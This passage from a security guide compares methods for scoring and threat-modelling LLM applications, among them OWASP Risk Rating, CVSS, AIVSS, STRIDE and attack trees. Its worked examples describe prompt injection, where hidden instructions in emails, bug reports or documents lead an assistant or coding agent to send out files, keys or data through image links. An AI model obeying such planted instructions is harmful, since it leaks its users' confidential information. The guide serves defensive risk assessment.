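| Business impact | Financial damage | Less than the cost of the fix (1), minor effect on annual profit (3), significant effect (7), bankruptcy (9) |
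| Business impact | Reputation damage | Minimal (1), loss of major accounts (4), loss of goodwill (5), brand damage (9) |
| Business impact | Non-compliance | Minor violation (2), clear violation (5), high-profile violation (7) |
| Business impact | Privacy violation | One person (3), hundreds (5), thousands (7), millions (9) |

The average of the eight attacker and weakness factors is the likelihood. The tester averages the technical and business factors separately, and uses the business average if there is good information behind it. Otherwise the technical average has to do. A score below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The tester then looks up the severity in a matrix:

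| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

In OWASP's example, the likelihood is 4.375, the technical impact 7.25 and the business impact 2.25. The severity would be High based on the technical impact, but OWASP rates it Low because the business would lose little.

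OWASP's page also gives the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact", which has caused confusion because the procedure combines the two scores in a matrix and never multiplies them. A likelihood of 4.5 and an impact of 4 have a product of 18, as do a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 6, but the matrix rates the first pair Medium and the second High. SimpleRisk, a risk management software company, gives an example with a likelihood of 5.35 and an impact of 3.5, which OWASP's matrix rates Medium. Multiplying them and rescaling from a maximum of 25 gives 7.49 out of 10, which the company's software labels High. Rescaling from 81, the largest possible product on OWASP's scales, would give only 2.3.

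People have also argued for years about the skill factor, which gives more points to more skilled attackers on the reasoning that they are more likely to succeed. OWASP links to mailing-list debates about it from 2013 and 2017. It no longer accepts edits to the factor, and it directs readers who want a more established method to alternatives such as NIST's SP 800-30.

### Losses and failures the factors leave out

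The business factors cover money, reputation, compliance and privacy, but not physical or psychological harm to users. They also leave out customers' financial losses, because "financial damage" means the effect on the company's profit. Suppose the retailer's chatbot reveals one customer's address to a violent former partner. The retailer might score this 1 for financial damage, 1 for reputation, 5 for non-compliance and, because only one person's data leaked, 3 for privacy. The average is 2.5, which is a low business impact.

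OWASP lets testers add factors, such as loss of human life for a military application. But if the retailer adds a fifth factor for harm to users and scores it 9, the average rises only to 3.8, which is medium. Averaging can also understate financial damage. A failure that bankrupts the company (9) but causes minimal reputation damage (1), a minor violation (2) and a leak about one person (3) averages 3.75, also medium. It is safer to rate the impact high if a failure would cause serious harm or bankruptcy, whatever the other factors average.

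The likelihood factors assume an attacker. When a chatbot misstates the returns policy, there is no attacker whose skill level or motive can be rated, so the method can't score most cases of Misinformation (LLM07) without changes. The retailer could instead base the likelihood on the error rate in a sample of answers.

### Prompt injection in the three example deployments

Prompt Injection (LLM01) does have an attacker, so the method can score it. The example below uses one attack on each deployment:

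- A visitor manipulates the retailer chatbot into giving an offensive answer and posts a screenshot. Ordinary code limits the order look-up to the customer who is logged in.
- A stranger emails a hidden instruction to an employee, and the office assistant sends confidential files to the stranger. The firm does not require approval for outgoing messages.
- Someone with a customer account plants an instruction in a bug report, and the coding agent uploads the keys stored on a programmer's machine. The keys open a database with several hundred customers' records.

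The points are illustrative judgements. They reflect losses to the retailer, the office assistant's supplier and the company that runs the coding agent. OWASP lists no option for "no violation" or "no data disclosed", so the table uses 0 for these.

| Factor | Retailer chatbot | Office assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Motive | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Opportunity | 9 | 9 | 7 |
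| Size of group | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Ease of discovery | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Ease of exploit | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Attackers' awareness | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Intrusion detection | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Likelihood (total ÷ 8)** | 53 ÷ 8 = 6.625, high | 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5, high | 46 ÷ 8 = 5.75, medium |
| Financial damage | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Reputation damage | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-compliance | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy violation | 0 | 7 | 5 |
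| **Business impact (total ÷ 4)** | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, low | 28 ÷ 4 = 7, high | 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5, high |
| **Severity** | Medium | Critical | High |

The office assistant ranks first, then the coding agent, then the chatbot. Anyone can test the chatbot directly, so an attack on it is more likely than one on the coding agent but would do much less damage. An attacker can also buy the office assistant and practise attacks on it. The coding agent is harder to study because outsiders can't see it working and may not know that the company uses one.

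If the chatbot's look-up tool accepted any order number, attackers could look up the addresses of thousands of customers, which gives them a possible reward. Motive would rise from 1 to 4, making the likelihood 56 ÷ 8 = 7. The retailer would rescore financial damage as 3, reputation as 5, non-compliance as 5 and privacy as 7, for an impact of 20 ÷ 4 = 5. The severity would rise from Medium to High, tying the chatbot with the coding agent.

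The chatbot's severity also depends on whether the retailer expects a minor or a significant effect on profit. If the retailer expects a significant effect, financial damage goes from 3 to 7, the impact becomes 24 ÷ 4 = 6, and the severity becomes Critical. That would move the chatbot from second place to first, level with the office assistant.

The method is much less sensitive to a strong safeguard. Suppose the office assistant's supplier adds an approval step that shows employees what the assistant will send and to whom, and its testers can no longer steal files. Ease of exploit falls from difficult (3) to theoretical (1), but the likelihood falls only from 7.5 to 7.25, and the severity stays Critical. Averaging lets high scores on other factors offset a low one, although an attack that fails at one necessary step fails completely. A sensible adjustment is to rate the likelihood low whenever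 testing shows that a necessary step is no longer practical, which would reduce the severity here to Medium.

### DREAD, CVSS and AIVSS

DREAD, which Microsoft developed, has five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The tester scores each from 1 to 10 and takes the average. The reproducibility factor is useful for language models because the same injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next. DREAD has no factors for legal duties, attackers' motives or existing defences.

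The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. The tester chooses from fixed answers about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage follows, and each answer has a weight. In version 3.1, an attack over a network has a weight of 0.85, and one that requires physical access has a weight of 0.2. The formula multiplies together the weights for access, complexity, privileges and user interaction, then multiplies the result by 8.22 to get an exploitability score, which it combines with an impact score. A network attack with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction scores 3.9 for exploitability. If another person has to click something, the score falls to 2.8.

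CVSS version 4.0 separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to connected systems. This helps with scoring the coding agent, because keys stolen from it may open several other systems. But the base score is the same wherever a flaw occurs, so it can't show whether the flaw exposes public help pages or a firm's contracts. Optional metrics adjust the score to a particular environment, but they don't cover the cost to the business.

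OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS 4.0 score for what an agent can do. The current version, 0.8, came out in March 2026, as Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion, a security company, describes it as early-stage. The tester scores ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1:

- its autonomy, and the power of its tools
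- how far natural language controls its actions
- how much it relies on information about its surroundings
- how unpredictable it is, and how hard its decisions are to trace
- its memory between sessions
- whether it can change identity or permissions
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

AIVSS then uses two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten properties ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

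AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goals of a long-running assistant through conversation. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the properties add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 7.1 after rounding, which is High. OWASP advises the owner of such an assistant to restrict its autonomy, tools or memory first, because fixing the underlying flaw would do little.

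One answer can change the score a lot. OWASP gives this assistant the full point for self-modification because it changes its own goals. But the full point is meant for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A tester who gave half a point would get a score of 6.7, which is Medium.

OWASP scores ten examples, all without mitigation. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10, with seven rated Critical and three High. AIVSS is therefore more useful for showing that agents make flaws more serious than for deciding which of an agent's flaws to fix first. Even with strong defences, the mitigation factor can't reduce a 10 below 6.7. OWASP calls that limit provisional and intends to adjust it as organisations report results.

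| Method | What it scores | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Risk Rating | A risk to one organisation | Attackers' motives and business losses | Harm to users, and failures without an attacker |
| DREAD | A threat | How reliably the attack works | Legal duties, motives and existing defences |
| CVSS 4.0 | A flaw in software | Damage to connected systems | Business losses |
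| AIVSS 0.8 | A flaw in an agent | The agent's powers, and the strength of its defences | Business losses, and failures with no flaw to score |

The Risk Rating Methodology is the best starting point of the four for scoring the ten OWASP categories in one deployment, because it is the only one with separate scores for business losses. CVSS and AIVSS are more useful for comparing individual flaws that testers have already found.

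The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has more recently proposed a CVSS-style scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy and the capability an attacker gains. The retailer would still have to work out what a jailbroken chatbot could do to its business.

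### Two studies from 2024

Two early studies applied these methods to language models. The first, *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, March 2024), scored two risks from OWASP's 2023 list for a hypothetical university that fine-tunes an open model to answer questions from students and staff.

| | Prompt injection | Training data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.75, high | 4.25, medium |
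| Technical impact | 3 | 4 |
| Business impact | 6 | 7 |
| Average of the two impacts | 4.5, medium | 5.5, medium |
| Severity in the study | High | Medium |
| Severity under OWASP's rule | Critical | High |

The last row shows the ratings recalculated under OWASP's rule, which uses the business impact alone when good information is available. Pankajakshan and colleagues instead averaged the technical and business impacts. With OWASP's rule, both risks rise by one level and prompt injection stays first.

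Some of the study's scores also don't match its written explanations. For prompt injection, the explanation describes a minimal disclosure of non-sensitive data, which is worth 2 points on OWASP's scale, but the score sheet gives 5 points for an extensive disclosure of critical data. Correcting the 5 to a 2 would lower the average impact from 4.5 to about 4.1, which is still medium.

Pankajakshan and colleagues also mapped all ten risks to three groups: developers who fine-tune models, developers who use another company's model, and end users. Prompt injection applied to all three groups, overreliance on the model's answers only to end users, and model theft only to developers who fine-tune models. The researchers calculated scores only for the fine-tuning developers, so the study shows which groups should consider each risk, but not whether a student would rank the risks differently from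 the university.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) reports a larger test, which used 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, two kinds of jailbreak, and poisoning. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI scored each attack with DREAD, CVSS 3.1, the OWASP method and SSVC, a decision tree for vulnerabilities. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged their scores.

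The scores varied little. For DREAD's damage factor, the standard deviation was less than 10% of the mean in five of the seven types. In CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks were rated as reaching the system over a network. In SSVC, 53 attacks got the same rating for whether a working exploit existed. DREAD's reproducibility factor varied more, by 21% among the prompt injections. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems can't adequately distinguish between attacks on language models, and called for new ones.

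The results support a narrower conclusion, because averaging three raters reduces variation and the models sometimes repeated their earlier numbers. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, and it changed some of the scores. The attacks also weren't tied to a particular deployment, which should account for much of the difference in scores. In the worked example above, the business impact of prompt injection ranges from 1.5 to 7 because the three applications have access to different data and can take different actions.

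Mansour Bahar and Wazan also changed OWASP's method when they reused it. They defined skill level as the expertise an attack needs, whereas OWASP means the expertise the attackers have, so a harder attack gets a higher likelihood. They also multiplied likelihood by impact to get a score but took the severity label from the matrix. As a result, two jailbreaks with the same score of 2.8 got different labels, Medium and High.

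The three models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes about what the factors mean. Their scores would still not vary where the attacks really do have the same answer, as with network access.

### Objections to numerical scores

Critics object that the points are ordered labels, but the calculation treats them as quantities. OWASP gives anonymous internet users 9 points and authenticated users 6, but nothing shows that anonymous users are one and a half times as dangerous. The spacing between the points can also change the severity rating. If OWASP had given "difficult" 4 points instead of 3, the coding agent's likelihood would be 48 ÷ 8 = 6, and its severity would rise from High to Critical.

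The AIVSS document acknowledges part of this problem. OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores across findings, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent because both are Critical. But the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies ordered labels to produce a severity band. Defenders of scoring can reply that a team needs only a rough order and can check the points against expert judgement. OWASP recommends adjusting the points until the method's ratings match those of a team of experts. This makes the scores more consistent but also builds in any mistakes the experts share.

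Decimal places make the scores look more certain than they are. The coding agent's likelihood score of 5.75 is only a quarter of a point below high, and nobody can estimate likelihood that precisely. A range shows the uncertainty better. If the company isn't sure whether the weakness is difficult or easy to discover, difficult or easy to exploit, and hidden or public knowledge, the likelihood could be anywhere from 5.75 to 7.125, making the severity High or Critical. To choose between the two, a team can check those three facts first.

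Raters also disagree. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan had three models score the damage from one jailbreak, the scores were 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. Perplexity AI also scored the effect on confidentiality differently when it used another method for the same attacks. Some disagreements disappear once everyone understands the question. GPT-4o lowered a discoverability score from 8 to 5 after the pair explained that discoverability did not mean how much researchers knew about the attack. Other disagreements reflect different assumptions about the target, and averaging the scores hides them. Scoring works better when two people score separately, compare their reasons and record any assumption they can't settle.

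Likelihood can also change with each model release. A new model may resist an injection that worked on the old one, or follow instructions hidden in images that the old one could not read. Attackers' tools also improve, and OWASP sets the default threat multiplier close to its maximum because AI systems can now turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. It advises rescoring after changes to the models, tools, memory or integrations, after new attack methods appear, and at regular reviews. Impact scores usually stay valid longer, because they measure the harm from a successful attack, which depends on what the application can reach. A new model alone does not change the number of customers in the retailer's database, so the retailer can keep its impact scores, rerun the same attacks on each new model, and update only the likelihood.

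Estimates in money avoid the problem of calculating with labels, since £20,000 is twice £10,000. Suppose the retailer thinks that a leak through the faulty look-up tool has a 1% to 10% chance of happening each year and would cost between £100,000 and £450,000. The expected yearly loss is between £1,000 and £45,000. A fix that costs £500 a year is worthwhile even at the bottom of that range, but the retailer needs a better estimate to decide on one that costs £10,000. The probabilities may still be guesses. The range also covers only the losses that the retailer is willing to price, so it can't replace a minimum standard for users' safety.

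A team that lacks even rough probabilities can use coarse tiers, such as SSVC's four decisions for a supplier: defer the fix, schedule it, release it outside the normal cycle, or act immediately. SSVC also includes a separate question about public safety, which the OWASP method lacks. OWASP's AIVSS team is developing a version of SSVC for agents, for use with the numerical scores. Critics point out that people can disagree about SSVC's questions too, and that a few tiers leave many ties. Ties are acceptable when the evidence doesn't show which of two risks is greater. The retailer can then start with whichever fix is cheaper or quicker, such as the few lines of code that limit the look-up tool to a customer's own orders.

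## Threat modelling: from a system diagram to a ranked list

Scoring methods apply to specific risks, such as a stranger's email that makes the office assistant send out a client's contract. Threat modelling is a way to find such risks by studying a system's design. A team draws the system, looks for ways each part could fail, and works out how those failures could combine to cause losses. It then ranks the results, chooses controls, and repeats the exercise when the system changes. Teams usually start before release, while the design is still easy to change.

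The office assistant, which reads customer firms' mail and documents and can send messages, illustrates each step.

### Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

The usual starting point is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. A first version for the office assistant might contain these:

| Element | In the office assistant |
|---|---|
| External entities | The employee, anyone who emails the employee or shares a document, and the company that hosts the model |
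| Processes | The search, the code that assembles the model's input, the model, and the code that runs tools |
| Data stores | Mailboxes, documents, the vector store and logs |
| Data flows | Incoming mail, search results, model inputs, replies and outgoing messages |

The team then marks the trust boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) marks eight in the design of a healthcare assistant, including boundaries around users, patient records, the model and outside services. It treats every flow that crosses a boundary as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside a boundary are safe.

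That assumption saves a lot of work, but it means a badly placed boundary can hide a serious risk. If the office assistant's supplier draws a single boundary around the vector store, a leak from one customer firm to another never crosses it. The supplier needs a boundary between customer firms inside the store.

The supplier can mark one trust boundary where a stranger's email enters and another where the model's output leaves, because no boundary can be reliably enforced within the model's input. Once the model has read the email, it is safest to assume that the stranger may have written the output too.

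### Finding threats with STRIDE

Microsoft introduced STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. The team goes through the diagram and asks which of the six could affect each element. The OWASP categories in the table are approximate matches, inferred from the definitions.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the office assistant | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S**poofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger's email appears to come from the finance director | LLM01 |
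| **T**ampering | Changing data or code without permission | An outsider edits a shared document to put false figures in later answers | LLM05 |
| **R**epudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The firm can't tell whether an employee or a hidden instruction caused a message | None |
| **I**nformation disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A search returns another firm's document | LLM02, LLM09 |
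| **D**enial of service | Making the system unavailable | Enormous attachments use up the firm's monthly allowance | LLM06 |
| **E**levation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger who can only send email gets the assistant to write to clients as the employee | LLM01, LLM03 |

STRIDE's repudiation category is a useful addition to the OWASP list, but STRIDE has no category for plausible wrong answers. If the assistant summarises a contract and leaves out the deadline, there has been no attack, so a team that relies on STRIDE's six categories may never record the problem.

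*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that newer methods have similar gaps. The study applied three methods designed for AI to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Like the office assistant, this system therefore takes input from outsiders. The study compared each method's findings with OWASP's 2025 categories, which are given here with their 2026 numbers.

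All three methods found threats of Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02), Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) and Unbounded Consumption (LLM06). Only two found Prompt Injection (LLM01). None found Excessive Agency (LLM03), Supply Chain (LLM04), Misinformation (LLM07), System Prompt Leakage (now part of LLM08) or Improper Output Handling (LLM10). Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) did not apply to the system.

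The methods therefore missed the third and fourth risks on OWASP's current list. The study covered only one system, and the researchers left a category blank when a match was unclear, so the true gaps may be smaller. The study measured coverage and did not rank the risks. When the researchers asked seven of the company's developers which threats were most valuable to know about, they consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure.

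An easy remedy is to use the ten categories as a checklist after STRIDE. Under Supply Chain, for example, the office assistant's team would ask what happens if an update to the PDF-reading software is malicious. Under Misinformation, the team would add the missing deadline.

### Building attack trees from the losses that matter

STRIDE produces a long list of separate threats, many of which do no damage alone. An attack tree connects them. The team puts a loss at the top and works backwards to the events that could cause it. One tree for the office assistant might look like this:

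**Loss: an outsider obtains a firm's confidential files**

- **Through a hidden instruction.** All three steps must succeed:
  - the instruction reaches the model, in an email *or* a shared document
  - the assistant can read the files
  - the data leaves the firm, in a message that nobody checks *or* through an image link in a reply
- **Through the shared index.** Both steps must succeed:
  - the attacker has an account at another customer firm
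  - the search returns results without checking which firm they belong to
- **Through a stolen login.** Both steps must succeed:
  - the attacker gets an employee's password
  - the assistant gives the files to anyone logged in as that employee

The supplier can close a route by blocking any one of the steps joined by "and", but has to block every alternative joined by "or". For example, requiring approval for messages does not close the first route if image links still work. The tree also includes an ordinary stolen password, which none of the ten LLM categories covers.

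The team draws a separate attack tree for each serious loss, such as an employee paying a thief after reading a manipulated summary. Despite the name, each tree should also include accidents.

In the March 2026 healthcare study, Nagaraja and Bahsi built trees for three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to those records. They published detailed scores for the first goal, rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings.

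| Harm | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 | Prompt injection |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 | Prompt injection |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 | Prompt injection, plus manipulation of the code that assigns tasks |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 | Poor separation of sessions |

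This list ranks patient harms rather than OWASP categories. Prompt injection is the main route to three of the four harms, so a ranking by category would have listed it once and hidden the difference between a misdiagnosis and an unnecessary scan.

Nagaraja and Bahsi based each likelihood on the most feasible route rather than an average of the routes, so blocking that route lowers a score only to the level set by the next most feasible one. Intercepting a user's web traffic, which they gave a likelihood of 3, could also lead to a misdiagnosis. Even if the developer blocked prompt injection completely, the misdiagnosis score would fall only from 20 to 15 and would still be the highest.

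Two researchers scored a representative design using their own judgement, and had not yet checked the scores with doctors or security practitioners. The impact scale measures clinical harm. Mixing up two patients' information ranks last here, but it may also breach privacy, which is counted in the tree for leaked records, so it is not necessarily the least important risk overall.

### Why the ten categories can't be ranked independently

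In the first route in the office assistant's tree, Prompt Injection is the cause, Excessive Agency is the means, and Sensitive Information Disclosure is the result. A team that scores these three OWASP categories separately counts one event three times and may miss that a single control could prevent it.

An April 2026 study of GitHub security advisories by Shifat and colleagues shows how often categories occur together. Of the 100 advisories in their sample, 37 had more than one label. The table converts their counts to 2026 numbers. The last column, calculated from their totals, shows how many advisories would have had both labels if the labels were unrelated.

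| Pair | Advisories with both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain (LLM04) and Excessive Agency (LLM03) | 12 | 8.8 |
| Prompt Injection (LLM01) and Excessive Agency (LLM03) | 10 | 3.6 |
| Prompt Injection (LLM01) and Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | 10 | 2.2 |
| Excessive Agency (LLM03) and Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | 8 | 2.4 |
| Prompt Injection (LLM01) and Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | 5 | 3.1 |
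| Excessive Agency (LLM03) and Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | 4 | 3.4 |

Supply Chain and Excessive Agency appear together most often, but mostly because both labels are common. The links between injection, agency and output handling are much stronger, with about three to five times as many shared advisories as expected by chance. Seven advisories had all three labels. In one, an attacker's prompt changed the values the model passed to a tool, the application did not check them, and another component ran them as a command.

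The link to disclosure is weak in these data. One likely reason is that an advisory describes a flaw in a package, and the annotators looked for the main way of exploiting it. Someone who can run commands on a server can usually read its files too, but an advisory about the commands may not mention the files. The study therefore supports the first half of the chain, from injection to action. The second half, from action to disclosure, depends on what data an application can reach. The sample has no advisories labelled Misinformation or System Prompt Leakage, so it can't show how those two risks connect to the others.

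The category assigned to a risk can also depend on which step of an attack the analyst looks at. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) scores the risk of an attacker running code through an LLM application in two settings. It classifies the risk as Improper Output Handling when a cloud application runs harmful code that the model has written, and as Prompt Injection when an agent obeys a hidden instruction in an email. The severity score is 7.1 in both cases.

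An example with invented figures shows how these links affect a ranking. The office assistant's supplier has estimated the average yearly loss from four paths:

| Path | Categories, in order | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant email files to a stranger | LLM01, LLM03, LLM02 | £60,000 |
| A hidden instruction makes a reply load an image whose address carries data out | LLM01, LLM10, LLM02 | £20,000 |
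| A search reveals one firm's data to another | LLM09, LLM02 | £30,000 |
| The assistant misunderstands an employee and emails a file to the wrong company | LLM03, LLM02 | £15,000 |

The total is £125,000. If the supplier instead adds up the losses for each category, it gets £330,000: £125,000 for LLM02 (disclosure), £80,000 for LLM01, £75,000 for LLM03, £30,000 for LLM09 and £20,000 for LLM10. Disclosure comes first only because every path ends there, so the supplier can't use its rank to decide what to fix.

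Comparing controls is more useful. The table assumes that employees catch every unwanted message when the assistant asks for approval.

| Control | Yearly saving if installed alone | Further saving once approval is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a message leaves the firm | £75,000 | – |
| A filter that stops half of all hidden instructions | £40,000 | £10,000 |
| A separate index for each firm | £30,000 | £30,000 |
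| Blocking images from outside addresses | £20,000 | £20,000 |

The filter is the second-best control at first but the worst once approval is in place, because approval already prevents most of the same losses. The supplier should therefore recalculate the ranking after choosing each control instead of working down the original list.

The result also depends on how well employees check messages. If they approve half of the unwanted ones, approval alone saves only £37,500, and the filter ranks first. Testing the approval step on real users would be more useful than refining the other estimates.

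### Ranking the paths and choosing controls

A team without monetary figures can score attack paths instead. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a second March 2026 study of the healthcare assistant, matched each step to a similar published vulnerability and used that vulnerability's CVSS exploitability score. Where an attacker had alternatives, the study used the score of the easiest, and where every step was necessary, it used the score of the hardest. It added impact once, at the end.

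Before any controls, 13 of the 15 main paths scored 7.5 out of 10, so the method barely ranked them. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they mostly modelled network attacks that need no special access, and gave each goal one kind of high impact. CVSS has too few levels to separate such similar paths. Nagaraja and Bahsi warn that equal scores don't mean that two risks have the same causes or fixes.

Adding controls made the scores more useful. The table shows the results for prompt injection that interferes with medical procedures. Costs run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). Where the table gives a range, it covers several controls.

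| Controls | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Accept sessions only from approved devices | 6.5 | 3 |
| Strengthen all five ways of reaching the model's input | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and separate the text that reaches the model | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Strengthen all five, and require human approval of high-impact actions | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Securing devices alone helped only a little, because attackers could get in another way. Adding human approval after strengthening all five did not lower the score further, because the other controls already limited the path. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see approval as a safeguard for dangerous medical actions, but a team with a limited budget might spend it on securing a different path.

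Scoring by the hardest necessary step gives a strong safeguard more effect on the score than averaging would. But the lower scores rest on assumptions about how well each control works, which the researchers did not check by attacking a real system. Their method also does not lower the score for logs and alerts, which can limit the damage from a break-in but don't make one harder.

The order of controls may not suit another application. The five ways in were a hijacked account, an infected computer, a malicious user, a stolen key and intercepted web traffic. An attacker who targets the office assistant needs none of these, because anyone can send an employee an email. Stronger logins would do little against that attack, so the supplier would do better to start with controls on what the assistant can read and send.

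### Repeating the exercise when the system changes

A threat model becomes out of date when someone adds a tool or a data source. Suppose the office assistant's supplier lets the assistant open web pages linked in emails. The diagram now needs a new external entity, the public web, and two new flows. The first brings in pages containing text written by strangers. The second sends out requests for pages, which can leak data because an attacker can get the assistant to put part of a confidential file in the web address.

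This adds a third way for data to leave the firm to the attack tree, and approval of outgoing messages doesn't stop it. The saving from the approval step may fall, even though the step itself hasn't changed. The supplier has to recheck every path that the new flows touch, but it doesn't have to start again.

The September 2025 review by Moia and colleagues shows how much a design can change the order. They selected 198 publications on attacks and defences, then used STRIDE and CVSS to score the threats in four scenarios. Where they gave a threat two scores, the table uses the higher one.

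| Scenario | Highest-scoring threat | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a model for a chatbot | Someone poses as a software supplier and provides a malicious component | 8.9 |
| Chatbot running on the user's own device | Local data leak, tied with an attacker gaining extra powers | 6.4 |
| Application using a model in the cloud | An attacker runs code through the application | 7.1 |
| Agent that assists a user | Leak of the sensitive data that the agent collects | 7.5 |

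Impersonating a user scores 6.4 in the cloud application but 5.0 on a device. An attacker can reach the cloud service from anywhere, but has to steal the device or infect it with malware. Wasting a user's paid allowance also scores higher on a device than in the general list of threats, because the attacker doesn't need high privileges there.

These scores compare the severity of flaws but give little information about a particular organisation's losses. Moia and colleagues also point out that insiders are a bigger concern when another company runs the cloud, but that CVSS cannot represent this. The results still support making a new ranking for each design instead of copying one from a similar product.

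### Tools and reference lists

Several published aids can speed up particular steps. One is OWASP's Threat Defense COMPASS, a spreadsheet-based guide to deciding which AI threats to deal with first. Teams using it repeat a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, but they have to supply their own judgements about their systems.

In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, published MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The team looks for threats within each layer and between layers. Because models and infrastructure have their own layers, MAESTRO may help the team find the supply chain risks that the three methods in the July 2026 study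 missed.

The Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more useful once a team knows which paths it wants to block. The first version, from July 2025, lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains and indicates which kinds of company are responsible for them. The office assistant's supplier and customers could use it to agree on who handles which controls.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO frameworks and the EU AI Act. If the supplier decides to give each firm a separate index, it can use the Crosswalk to look up which other requirements the change might help meet. The Crosswalk does not rank risks, so a risk that appears in many frameworks is not necessarily more serious.

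### Time, and who is in the room

Critics say that threat modelling is slow and that its results depend on who takes part, and they are partly right on both counts. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research which found that STRIDE takes a lot of time and that analysts still miss threats. The email system in their own study was fairly small, but its diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Asking all six STRIDE questions about each of these 46 elements would mean 276 questions.

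The researchers analysed only the four processes that used generative AI and the 11 flows in and out of them, which would reduce the total to 90. This is a sensible start, although it can miss conventional problems elsewhere, such as a stolen password. A team with little time could start with the flows that cross a trust boundary and one tree for its worst loss. That may be enough for the museum's chatbot, which has no tools and no private records to retrieve.

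Software can also help. The seven developers preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with its own tool, on all seven survey questions, including the one about effort. They also asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their work-tracking system. But they had only read a report about the methods, not used them, so their answers are first impressions.

Threat modelling needs people from different teams because no one knows the whole system. In their system-level study, Nagaraja and Bahsi describe security, software and machine learning teams that lack a common language for threats. At the office assistant's supplier, a security engineer may think of stolen logins and a machine learning engineer of poisoned documents. Someone from customer support may be the only person who knows that many firms have switched off approval for messages. All three should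 take part, and they can each list threats alone before they meet so that the most confident speaker doesn't set the agenda.

The choice of method also affects the result. The same team could have missed prompt injection, the first risk on OWASP's list, if it had used the one method that does not include it. Comparing the finished model with the ten categories catches that kind of omission, whoever took part.

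A team that skips threat modelling and uses OWASP's published order still depends on people's judgement, mainly the votes of practitioners who did not consider its application. A threat model at least records the team's assumptions, so a newcomer can find and correct the mistaken ones.

Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest that language models could draft attack trees from a written description and propose missing steps, with people checking the results. This could save much of the time spent on drawing and listing. Reviewers would still need to compare the description with the running system, because a model working from the statement "employees approve all messages" can't identify firms that have turned approval off.

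## Consumer applications

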